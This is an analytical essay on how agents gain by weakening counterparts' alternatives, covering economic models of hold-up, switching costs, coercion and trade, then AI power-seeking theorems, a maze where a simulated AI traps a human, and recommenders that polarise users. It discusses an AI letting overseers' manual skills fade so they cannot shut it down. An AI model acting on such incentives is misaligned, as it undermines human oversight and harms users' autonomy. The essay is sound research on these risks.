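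A may also deal with one supplier after another. If it exploits the first, it gets $50 once and then $10 in every later year, because no later supplier will buy the equipment. If it holds back, it gets $35 every year, which is better if A values a dollar next year at more than 37.5 cents today. Patience made damage more tempting in the haggling models, but here it favours restraint, provided later suppliers find out what happened to the first.

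### Inviting a competitor

An agent whose promises aren't credible can sometimes change the situation so that it doesn't need to make one. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) consider a monopolist with a new product that customers must pay to set up. The monopolist can raise its price once they have paid, and it cannot credibly promise not to, so customers who anticipate this hold back. If the setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to face competition after customers have adopted the product.

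In the parts example, A could do the reverse of paying off the wholesaler and help another manufacturer start using the same kind of part, so that B would always have a second customer. If that kept B's fallback at $40, B would buy the equipment and A would get $35 instead of $10. A should therefore be willing to pay up to $25 to bring in the other manufacturer, even though this strengthens the position of A's supplier.

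Farrell and Gallini find that when setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically earn as much without committing itself on price. It could offer an introductory discount instead, which can easily cover a customer's $5 setup cost. To cover a $500 one, the seller might have to give the product away and pay the customer as well. A monopolist therefore has the most reason to invite a rival when customers must risk a lot before finding out how it will behave.

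### Cheap at first, expensive later

A can also let B know exactly what will happen and compensate it in advance. If A pays B slightly more than $10 before B buys the equipment, B can accept a $50 share later and still cover its costs. A ends up with nearly $40, more than the $35 it would get by leaving B's fallback intact.

But even if A couldn't damage B's fallback, it could charge B a fee of just under $5 for the contract and still end up with nearly $40. When the parties can freely pay each other at the start, A gains nothing by weakening B later, and it loses if the weakening costs anything.

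In consumer markets, the payment in advance is usually a low price. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys markets with *switching costs*, which are what a customer loses by moving from one provider to another. Suppose a shopkeeper needs two deliveries of bread, and each would cost either of two bakers $40 to make. Changing bakers would cost her $20 because she would have to refit her shelves. Her current baker can therefore charge up to $60 for the second delivery before she would save money by switching. Winning her first order is worth an extra $20 later, so competition pushes the first price down to $20. She pays $80 in all, which is what the two deliveries cost to make.

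Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff". A shopkeeper who fully understands it still takes the cheap first delivery and pays $60 for the second. In this simple case she loses nothing, because the low first price has already compensated her for the weaker position the baker puts her in after she orders. If the bakers competed less and the first price were $40, he would keep the extra $20.

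The outcome for customers therefore depends on how fully sellers compete away their later profits, and Farrell and Klemperer think sellers often fail to do so. Sellers may compete through wasteful marketing instead of lower prices. Customers tend to buy too much while the product is cheap and too little afterwards, and the prices give them misleading signals about when to switch. Sellers may also focus on their established customers and stop competing for each other's. The effect of switching costs on average prices depends heavily on what customers expect, but Farrell and Klemperer judge that they are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. They also conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible with rivals' too often, since incompatibility can be more profitable, especially for dominant firms, even when it is inefficient.

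### Workers who cannot leave

In these markets the customer can at least decline the first offer. Forced labour removes that choice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend money on making refusal worse for a worker. They call this spending "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. If the worker's outside option is ū and the employer chooses an amount of coercion g, refusing the job leaves her with

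ū − g

The employer also offers a contract that may reward success and punish failure. The worker chooses her effort, a, which is the probability that the work succeeds. She has no savings, so the employer cannot fine her.

Each extra unit of coercion allows the employer to pay one unit less after a success. He saves nothing after a failure, because he pays nothing then anyway. The expected saving is therefore a, and it plays much the same part as the bargaining weight in the earlier formulas. Coercion costs him ηχ(g), where η reflects how expensive the law and technology make coercion, and χ rises more and more steeply. He increases g until the next unit costs as much as it saves:

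χ′(g) = a / η

If χ(g) is g²/2 and η is 0.1, the employer chooses 5 units of coercion when effort is 0.5 and 8 when it is 0.8. An employer who wants harder work has to pay rewards more often, so he gains more by making each one smaller.

Coercion and effort therefore rise together. This is the case in which a party with a worse fallback produces more, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard it as consistent with historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's finding that slaves in the American South were highly productive. But coercion always reduces the combined welfare of the two sides. A unit of coercion lowers the worker's welfare by one unit, while at an effort of 0.8 it saves the employer only 0.8, before he pays for the guns. If coercion is cheap enough, he even pushes effort above the level that would produce the most value after subtracting the burden on the worker.

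In this model, a worker with a better outside option can demand more, and the employer responds by asking for less effort and using less coercion. In the haggling models, by contrast, an agent gained most from attacking a partner's alternative when it was good enough to leave for. The results differ because the employer here has to motivate the worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could dictate her effort, the amount of coercion would not depend on her outside option.

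Their model still has a form of hold-up. When workers can invest before the employer decides how much to invest in guns, they put too little into skills that make them more productive for him, because he coerces productive workers more. They put extra effort into skills that would help them elsewhere, and may even have reason to sabotage his equipment. This may explain why slavery was common in tasks that mainly required effort and rarer in those that required care, although the historian Stefano Fenoaltea had attributed that pattern to the difficulty of motivating care by punishment. An agent that weakens its counterpart's alternatives can therefore get more of the work it can measure and reward, but less voluntary investment beforehand.

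### Trade between states

States that depend on each other for trade usually have more room to respond than a coerced worker does. The economist Albert Hirschman examined how a country might manipulate unequal economic relations to gain influence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), as he recalled in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). He was concerned about trade concentrated on a few large partners, and proposed an index to measure it. The usual way to calculate such an index is to add up the squares of the partners' shares. A country that sells 80 percent of its exports to one neighbour and 20 percent to another scores 0.68, while one that sells equally to five scores 0.20.

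One of Hirschman's cases was Nazi Germany, which paid more than world market prices for Eastern European exports. He accepted that such hidden subsidies could buy influence, but denied that influence required them. Like the baker's better bread, the subsidy makes the relationship more valuable without damaging anything else. It becomes dangerous later if the exporters stop looking for other customers. Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and deal with reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the same strategy in current efforts to stockpile rare earths and become self-sufficient in semiconductors.

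*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how such defences affect the stronger party. In the model, a powerful country, the hegemon, controls a service that others use. The main example is an international payment system, which becomes more useful as more people join it. Foreign banks can also use a payment system in their own country. The hegemon tells each bank to meet its demands or lose access, so its power over the bank equals the difference between what the bank earns with the hegemon's service and what it would earn without it.

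The hegemon widens that gap in two ways. It encourages banks to use its own system, which makes that system better for everyone. It also discourages them from using their home systems, more than is efficient, because a home system with few users is a poor alternative. Each bank is too small to affect the quality of its home system, so it ignores that effect when choosing which system to use.

Governments that foresee this can act before the hegemon makes its demands. The hegemon will take the entire gap, so a country will keep only what it could have earned at home. Any use of the hegemon's system draws users away from the home system and reduces that amount. In the basic model, the country's best response is therefore to subsidise its home system and keep its banks off the hegemon's altogether. When every country does this, the hegemon has no power left, and all of them are worse off than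 if there had been neither coercion nor defence against it. Clayton and his co-authors call this result "stark" and expect, under more general assumptions, a tendency towards fragmentation rather than a complete break.

The hegemon can earn more by limiting how much it takes. Suppose a country earns $100 with access to the hegemon's service and $60 without it, so the hegemon could take $40. If the country bans the service, its home system improves and it earns $70, while the hegemon gets nothing. A binding promise to take only a tenth of the $100 would leave the country with $90 and the hegemon with $10, so both would gain. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can serve as such commitments. The promise must be binding because the hegemon could again take $40 once the country has let its home system decline.

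Targets can also resist after the pressure has begun. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) treats a trade dispute as a Nash bargain in which both governments suffer political pressure until trade resumes. The country under attack concedes half the difference between its own pressure and the coercer's, so retaliation reduces the concession by half of the pressure it adds to the coercer. The model also assumes a social norm against giving in, which lets a country absorb some shortages before they create pressure. Suppose a shortage of 30 units puts a country under a pressure of 30, while the coercer is under a pressure of 10. The country concedes 10. If its people will tolerate a shortage of 20 units, its pressure falls to 10 and it concedes nothing.

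### Where the damage still pays

The strategy works best on a counterpart that is already committed. In the parts example, a supplier that has bought the equipment can't undo the purchase, so A gains $15 from weakening that supplier. A loses $25 for every prospective supplier that hears about this and stays away. If A treats all suppliers alike, exploitation pays once existing suppliers outnumber prospective ones by more than five to three. Farrell and Klemperer describe a similar incentive for firms that have to charge old and new customers the same price. Firms with many old customers care more about profiting from them, which leaves room for small entrants to win the new ones. An agent that treats its partners well while it is growing may therefore have reason to stop later, even if its objective has not changed.

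Weakening a partner's fallback can also be profitable if enough partners don't foresee it. Suppose A does this to every supplier it gets. It earns $50 from each supplier that didn't foresee it, and $10 elsewhere for each one that did and stayed away. That beats a steady $35 per supplier only if more than 62.5 percent don't foresee it. But if A can tell the two kinds apart, it can exploit the unwary and reassure the rest, so even a few unwary suppliers make the tactic worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Beate Andrees and Patrick Belser's finding that many forced labour relationships today begin with false promises of good conditions at a plantation or a mine.

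Some counterparts can see what is happening but *cannot coordinate*. Suppose ten shops buy from the same wholesaler, whose delivery round is profitable only if at least five of them stay. The baker offers each shop a dollar off every delivery if it leaves the wholesaler. Each shopkeeper is tempted, because one shop's order probably won't decide whether the round survives. Once six have accepted, the wholesaler stops coming, and the baker can raise the price for all ten. A buying club, one of Emerson's ways to restore balance, could refuse the offer on everyone's behalf. A government can do the same for its banks, although it may also become a target. In a separate paper on whom to coerce, Clayton and colleagues point out that a government under pressure may be able to influence domestic firms that the hegemon could not easily reach.

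Finally, a counterpart may have *nowhere else to go*. The supplier in the example stays away because buying the equipment would lose it $10. If sitting idle would lose it $15, it would buy the equipment anyway, knowing it would lose $10. Weakening a party that already has no alternatives gains little, so the profit comes mostly from removing its last good one. Clayton and his co-authors find that power rises disproportionately as a supplier approaches full control of an input. Their model uses a standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 5 (a measure of how readily buyers swap one version for another), losing a supplier of half the input raises the cost of that input by 19 percent. The increase is 61 percent if the lost supplier provided 85 percent of the input, and 111 percent if it provided 95 percent. A small alternative can therefore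 give a buyer substantial protection, so a dominant supplier has a strong reason to get rid of it.

A party can also lose its alternatives because other agents are using the same strategy. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, some workers who escape one coercive employer end up with another. Each unit of average coercion lowers every worker's outside option by one unit if half of those who escape do, and by four units if four in five do. Employers coerce more when workers' outside options are worse, so one employer's investment in coercion makes such investment more profitable for the others.

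## Would agents with many different goals have reason to do this?

The baker, the coercive employer and the hegemon all wanted money or something close to it, but an AI system could have almost any objective, from keeping a warehouse tidy to proving theorems. If only a few unusual objectives gave a system reason to weaken the people it deals with, designers could avoid them. But if most objectives did, any system whose goals nobody fully understood would be a concern.

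### Options and POWER

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. The means they propose include staying alive, keeping one's present goals, and gathering resources and information. Staying alive, for example, is useful both to a robot that fetches coffee and to one that makes paperclips, because either would fail if someone destroyed it. In Bostrom's 2012 definition, such means make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

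Alexander Turner and his colleagues put part of this idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They measured how useful it is to be in a given situation when one doesn't yet know what one will want:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, describes how far ahead the agent looks. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of a reward now. V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it always made the best choice for R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which doesn't depend on what the agent can do next. E averages over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average of future rewards, so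 that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a program runs a bakery and must choose one daily routine to follow for good. We don't know the program's goal, so we treat the reward from each routine as equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Its POWER is the average reward from the best routine it can choose, which for k routines is k/(k + 1). With three routines, that is 3/4. If the owner switches the program off, it has only one possible future, and its POWER is 1/2.

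Turner and his colleagues proved a more general result. If one state offers everything another does, apart from a relabelling of the outcomes, and possibly more, it has at least as much POWER for "most" reward functions. "Most" means that if a reward function's numbers are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER as give the second more. They also proved that, under some further conditions, moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. People therefore usually read this work as predicting that agents will keep their options open, gain new ones and avoid being switched off.

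The tendency has exceptions because seeking POWER can be a detour, as Turner (2022) notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. A program that can already follow its preferred routine has no reason to spend a week making other routines available.

The formula has no term for another party's fallback. The shopkeeper affects the program's POWER only through what she lets it do. Suppose she will accept two of four routines while she still has the wholesaler, and all four once the wholesaler has gone. Driving off the wholesaler then raises the program's POWER from 2/3 to 4/5. If she would have accepted all four anyway, the program gains nothing. If she is so angry that she gives up fresh bread, leaving the program with one routine, its POWER drops to 1/2. The formula can compare these situations only once we know how her response depends on her fallback.

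Turner and his colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They did not prove this, and Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they offered little argument for it.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, investigated the conjecture by adding a second agent, with a simulated human and a simulated AI moving one cell at a time around a small grid. Their largest published example with two agents was a maze with 31 open cells. They drew the two agents' reward functions independently, so neither agent's final goals gave any information about the other's.

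They trained the human first, while the AI moved at random. Then they froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI to do as well as possible against it. They chose this order because they thought a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a person that the person would seem to stand still. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and extended POWER to two agents by averaging how well each agent could expect to do from every pair of positions.

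The human's POWER was generally lower when the AI had more room to move. In one comparison between short-sighted agents, with the human in the same cell, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction. Across all positions, the two agents' POWER tended to move in opposite directions. The table gives the correlations, where −1 means they moved in exactly opposite directions and 0 means there was no overall tendency.

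| | The agents can share a cell | The agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Agents with unrelated final goals still came to value opposing situations. Forbidding them to share a cell weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, because it gave them a common interest in staying out of each other's way, but it made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The far-sighted AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo were surprised by how suddenly the evidence for this tactic appeared once γ rose somewhere above 0.9.

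This falls short of showing that the AI had reason to make the human depend on it. When the agents could pass through each other, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood. The negative correlations there mostly reflect the human losing POWER when the AI had more freedom, and the AI gained little from restricting the human. It did gain from blocking the corridor, but the human in the corridor was not supplying anything that the AI needed. The rewards also depended on both agents' positions, so a randomly chosen goal could easily include a preference about where the human stood. That gives the AI a reason to control the human that many real goals might not.

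Freezing the human also removes the reactions that protected the supplier in the parts example. The human can't learn to avoid the corridor or refuse to enter the maze. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, and they published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They found a few cases of conflict between agents with unrelated goals, but we can't tell from their work how common such cases are.

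### Does one agent's power cost another?

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes, without using mazes or reward at every step. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome over another.

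Tarsney proves that if one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But few real choices are like this, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

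The choice in his proof is easy to follow with three outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 60 percent, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome except the worst should rule out the worst, because it is then certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the 60 percent chance, because ruling out another outcome would give it only a 50 percent chance.

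Weakening a counterpart's fallback can present a similar choice. Paying off the wholesaler gives the baker a chance of a higher price, but also a greater risk that the shopkeeper stops dealing with him. A baker saving for an expensive oven might take that risk, while one who only has to cover his rent might not. If we don't know which sort of baker he is, instrumental convergence alone isn't enough to predict what he will do.

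Tarsney also asks whether seeking power for oneself means taking it from others, and he gives an example where it doesn't. A group of friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree, so each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney finds it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. He leaves open the question of when disempowering others would be a convergent goal.

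Games at the two extremes give part of an answer. The forum post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER is scarce when the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. A partial result suggests that POWER isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff. The bread trade lies somewhere between these cases, because the baker and the shopkeeper both want the delivery to happen but disagree about the price.

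Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. He thinks it may be relatively uninformative in a world of many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. This is a problem for anyone who expects dependence to follow from convergence. An agent that can get nearly anything by itself doesn't need to bargain, and one that still has to bargain probably lives among many strong parties, where its goals are harder to guess from general principles. An agent on its way to near-absolute power could still need suppliers and helpers, but probably for a limited time.

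### The argument in five premises

The argument for a convergent incentive to cultivate dependence needs to include the bargaining that the general theorems leave out. It can be put like this:

1. The agent needs something from the counterpart.
2. The agent and the counterpart want different things.
3. The agent can affect the counterpart's fallback.
4. A worse fallback gets the agent better terms.
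5. No cheaper means would serve the agent as well.

If all five hold, the agent has an incentive to make the counterpart more dependent. The incentive is convergent only if all five hold for a wide range of goals and situations.

An agent gains little by making another agent dependent on it if it can easily replace that agent. Suppose the baker can supply either the shop or a café, and the café would give him a profit of $55 a day. Even if the shopkeeper had no wholesaler to buy from, she would pay at most $95 for a delivery, which would also leave him $55. He gains nothing by making her dependent on him, because he can already earn as much from the café.

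Most AI systems, however, need at least someone's permission to keep running. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an early shutdown reduces how much an agent achieves of any goal that takes time. An overseer's dependence can prevent a shutdown. Suppose a fault in a firm's ordering system costs $2,000 a day. If the clerks can still place orders by hand at an extra cost of $500 a day, the manager will switch the system off. If they have forgotten how, and doing without the system would cost $3,000 a day, she will probably leave it running. A system could have reason to let those skills fade even if it has no interest in money. This seems to me the most promising route from convergence to dependence, since it relies only on the usefulness of staying in operation. It doesn't apply to a system that finishes its task in an hour and has no further goals.

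**Conflict.** If the agent wants exactly what its counterpart wants, it has nothing to extract. When Harris and Suo gave their two agents identical rewards, the conflict disappeared. But two parties with unrelated final goals can still disagree about the terms of a deal. Suppose a baker wants money for a boat and a shopkeeper wants it for a new roof. Neither cares about the other's project, but in a deal between them, a higher price helps one at the other's expense. Instrumental convergence can create conflict in this way, because many goals require the same resources.

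Partly shared goals reduce the incentive without necessarily removing it. Suppose an agent with half the bargaining power values each dollar its counterpart receives as much as w dollars of its own, and there is an 80 percent chance of a deal. Taking a dollar off the counterpart's fallback moves 50 cents to the agent if they agree. If they don't, the counterpart loses the whole dollar. The agent's expected gain, before the cost of doing the damage, is

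0.8 × (0.5 − 0.5w) − 0.2w = 0.4 − 0.6w

This is positive until w reaches about 0.67, so an agent can care quite a lot about its counterpart and still gain by its own measure, particularly if it is confident that they will reach a deal.

**Influence.** No theorem about random goals can establish whether an agent can affect a counterpart's alternatives, because that depends on the agent's abilities and position. A program that only sets the price of bread, for example, can't bribe a wholesaler. But influence doesn't require anything as dramatic as bribery. An assistant that does a task for someone every day can affect that person's ability to do it alone, and it may only have to keep quiet as the skill fades.

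**Better terms.** A partner's ability to stay away, resist or refuse to invest already limits this premise, and so does the agent's goal. A baker who needs only $65 for his delivery, and already gets it, has no use for $75. But better terms can also mean a more secure trade, so he might still want the shopkeeper to depend on him. At $65, she would leave if the wholesaler's offer improved by more than $10 a day. If she had only packaged bread to fall back on, it would take an improvement of more than $30.

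An agent may also do better by giving its partners a reason to trust it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the usual convergent goals have exceptions when other agents' behaviour depends on what an agent wants. For example, an agent usually has reason to keep its goals unchanged, but changing them can make it easier to strike deals. In the parts example, A lost $25 because it couldn't credibly promise to leave its supplier's fallback alone. If the supplier could inspect A's goals, A would gain by adopting one that ruled out damaging the fallback. Ordinary firms can't easily do this, but an AI system might be able to if its partners could reliably check its goals.

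**No easier means.** The agent could find another partner, improve what it offers, or ask. Even if agents with different goals all sought better terms, that wouldn't show that they would all seek them in the same way. If the counterpart is an obstacle and the agent needs nothing else from it, removing it might even take fewer resources than making it dependent. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) compares this to how "executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing them". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, gives a reason against removal. It could leave the agent with fewer parties to interact with, and therefore fewer options.

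The premises fit together best for an agent that has enough influence to weaken its counterpart but can't replace it or do without its consent. Many commercial AI systems could be in this position, since their users can leave and the firms that run them can switch them off. But the position comes from the system's circumstances, and in different circumstances the same objective could lead it to leave a counterpart's alternatives alone.

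### Useful and pursued

Even if all five premises hold, the agent may not act on the incentive. Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that many agents would be likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the others for one of them.

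He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting reward functions. Suppose designers replace the state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland has so many states that, according to the theorems, most reward functions would favour going there. Either designers can use this trick to keep agents out of trouble, or a sensible agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike. If such an agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of states was never a good guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

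The bakery example has the same weakness. If the four routines differed only in the colour of the paper bags, going from two routines to four would mean very little.

Thorstad also objects to the argument from shuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most shuffles would favour some crime. That doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a shuffle, and the values of a trained AI system don't either.

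These objections weaken the general theorems more than the five-premise argument, which doesn't count states and only requires that the agent would benefit from better terms or from staying in operation. Thorstad is also attacking a much stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cultivating dependence can be far less drastic, and an agent that would never seek that much power might still fail to mention that a customer's oven is rusting.

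Another dispute is over how much an AI system's apparent moral understanding should reassure us. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already replied to this kind of argument, arguing that a system may know what people want and still not act on it if its objective is something else. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when pursuing a goal, especially when the harmful option looks as innocent as a convenient service.

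*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an agent flexible enough to cope with a complex world can't have one rigid goal that determines everything it does. It adds that language models take most of their values from the people whose writing they learned from. Both claims make an agent that sacrifices everything to a single aim seem less likely, but an agent with many aims can still have a reason to weaken a counterpart, alongside its reasons not to. Some of the people whose writing models learn from have also locked in customers, tied up suppliers and kept out rivals, so learning from them doesn't guarantee much restraint in business.

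Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's values, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so agents could still tend to seek power overall. Thorstad can answer that we do know something, because developers choose how to train their systems, but the strength of this answer depends on how well we know what that training produces.

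*The Veto Variable* accepts, in reply to Gallow, that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its strength. The same applies here. A baker who likes the shopkeeper may leave the wholesaler alone if her leaving would be worth $10 a day to him, but pay her to leave if it would be worth $1,000. Turner reports a related mathematical result for a broad class of decision procedures, including some that don't find the best action. As the power at stake increases, more of their possible settings lead them to seek it.

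## Why would a system rewarded for engagement weaken its users' alternatives?

A system trained to bring users back can do better when they have worse alternatives, even if it doesn't bargain with them. The baker gained from the shopkeeper's weaker fallback because they had to agree on a price. Users of a free news feed or a chatbot only decide whether to return, and its designers may train it simply to make them return.

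*Engagement* means measured use of a service, such as time spent, clicks, messages or return visits. Suppose the designers reward return visits. Let v be the value of the service to a user and a the value of her best alternative, which could be a rival service, a book or doing the task herself. A common model of choice gives the probability that she returns as

1 / (1 + e^−(v − a))

If the service's value to the user (v) equals the alternative's (a), the user returns 50 percent of the time. Raising v by 1 lifts this to 73 percent. Lowering a by 1 has the same effect, because the return rate depends only on the difference between v and a. A reward for return visits is therefore the same whether the service improves or the alternative worsens by that amount.

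The user certainly can. In this model v and a are averages, and chance influences decide which option she prefers on a given day. Apart from a constant, the average value of the option she picks is

ln(e^v + e^a)

If v and a both start at 0, this comes to 0.69. Improving the service raises it to 1.31, and worsening the alternative lowers it to 0.31.

The system's gain from weakening an alternative depends on how undecided the user is, whereas in the bargaining models the gain from damaging a fallback depended on the agent's bargaining weight. The system gains most when the user's alternative is about as good as the service. If v is already 3 higher than a, the user returns 95 percent of the time, and lowering a by 1 adds only about 3 percentage points.

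Designers build systems around return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal objective for a recommender as whether a user will come back and stay active within a set time. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) calls retention the ultimate objective of many services that match people with each other, because they depend on subscriptions. But its method predicts whether a user will stay from the number of matches she receives, so the system can raise the prediction only by finding her more matches. A reward for retention can lead a system to weaken its users' alternatives only if the system can affect those alternatives and its training captures the resulting change in retention.

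The problem is easy to miss in the data. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which uses experimental evidence from Netflix, sets *a*, the value of watching nothing on the service, to zero. In its model, better recommendations increase viewing by leading people to titles that suit them. Setting *a* to zero is sensible for comparing recommendations, but an analyst who always did so would credit the service with any rise in viewing, even one caused by a fall in *a*.

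### The path from decision to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check an objective for incentives of this kind before anyone trains a system on it. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, starting at the agent's decision and ending at its reward. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something in between if influencing that thing alone would make a difference to its reward. More exactly, let U be the agent's reward, and let U_X(d) be the reward it would get if X took the value that some decision d would give it, while everything else stayed as it was. The incentive exists if, given what the agent knows, every optimal policy has

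E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U]

They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive over X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what she clicks on. A system rewarded for clicks may therefore gain from changing her opinions, perhaps by making her more emotional, because her clicks may then be easier to predict.

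The same drawing works for alternatives. Suppose a writing assistant earns a reward whenever a student comes back. Today it can explain how to structure an essay or write the essay for her:

what the assistant does today → how well she writes alone next month → whether she comes back → reward

How well the user writes without the assistant affects whether she comes back, because writing unaided is her alternative to using it. The quality of the help she gets today also affects whether she comes back, and this is the influence the designers had in mind. Removing the reward for coming back would remove the incentive to act on either.

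If the assistant received a fixed reward for each student regardless of what happened next, a student might still forget how to write, but this would be a by-product that the assistant had no incentive to cause. A control incentive does not imply an intention, a distinction that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also draws.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. The designer has to know which arrows to draw, and the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. For example, the assistant might gain a great deal or almost nothing by affecting the user's writing skill.

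### How far ahead the system looks

Weakening a user's alternatives usually takes time to increase engagement. Suppose a news service has links to other sites, and v and a are both 0 for one of its readers. Removing the links makes the service less useful, so v drops permanently by 0.5. The reader also loses track of the other sites, so a is lower by 1 from tomorrow. Her chance of visiting is then 38 percent today and 62 percent on every later day, compared with 50 percent if the links stay.

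A system rewarded only for today's visit keeps the links. If each day's visit counts γ times as much as the previous day's, the system gains by removing them whenever γ is greater than one half. The system gains from this damage because future visits count toward its reward, which also gives it a reason to keep its users satisfied next year.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that designers cannot reliably avoid the problem by rewarding only the present click. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and the training method *reveals* it if a capable learner would come to act on it. A method that rewards only immediate results can hide an incentive that is still present, and a small change to the method can reveal it.

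Krueger and his colleagues tested programs in a simple game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Programs trained to count only the current round learned to defect, as intended. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate even though nobody had changed the reward, because the outer layer selected programs whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

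Another common method, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five, even though it had no outer layer and counted only the current round. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. A program that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so when it cooperates again, it tends to collect the extra point earned in the previous round, and its estimates wrongly credit the current round.

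They also simulated a news recommender, scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. It could raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with more predictable readers. The simulation assumed that people grow more interested in any topic they see at the top of the page, and that readers who like the top article use the service more. With the outer layer, accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests shifted more and the mix of readers changed more quickly. Usually only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps.

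Some of this would have happened anyway, because the simulation made all recommendations change readers, so the relevant result is the increase caused by the outer layer. That increase appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. To prevent it, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner from one copy of the environment to another, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

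A firm could add an outer layer without thinking of it as training. If it runs ten versions of a short-sighted recommender and each quarter keeps the ones that retain users best, it is selecting for long-term effects on users, much as the baker did with his monthly delivery experiments.

### Recommenders that change their users

Two other simulations show what a system might learn when it does look ahead. In Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, a program makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns a reward for each click. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more attached to their own side, a simplified version of an effect reported in research on social media.

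The program learned a strategy with three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying her preferences. It then mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked on, but which made her more likely to click on left-wing ones. It showed her left-wing articles for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on users who weren't included in its training. It did not polarise centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to do so.

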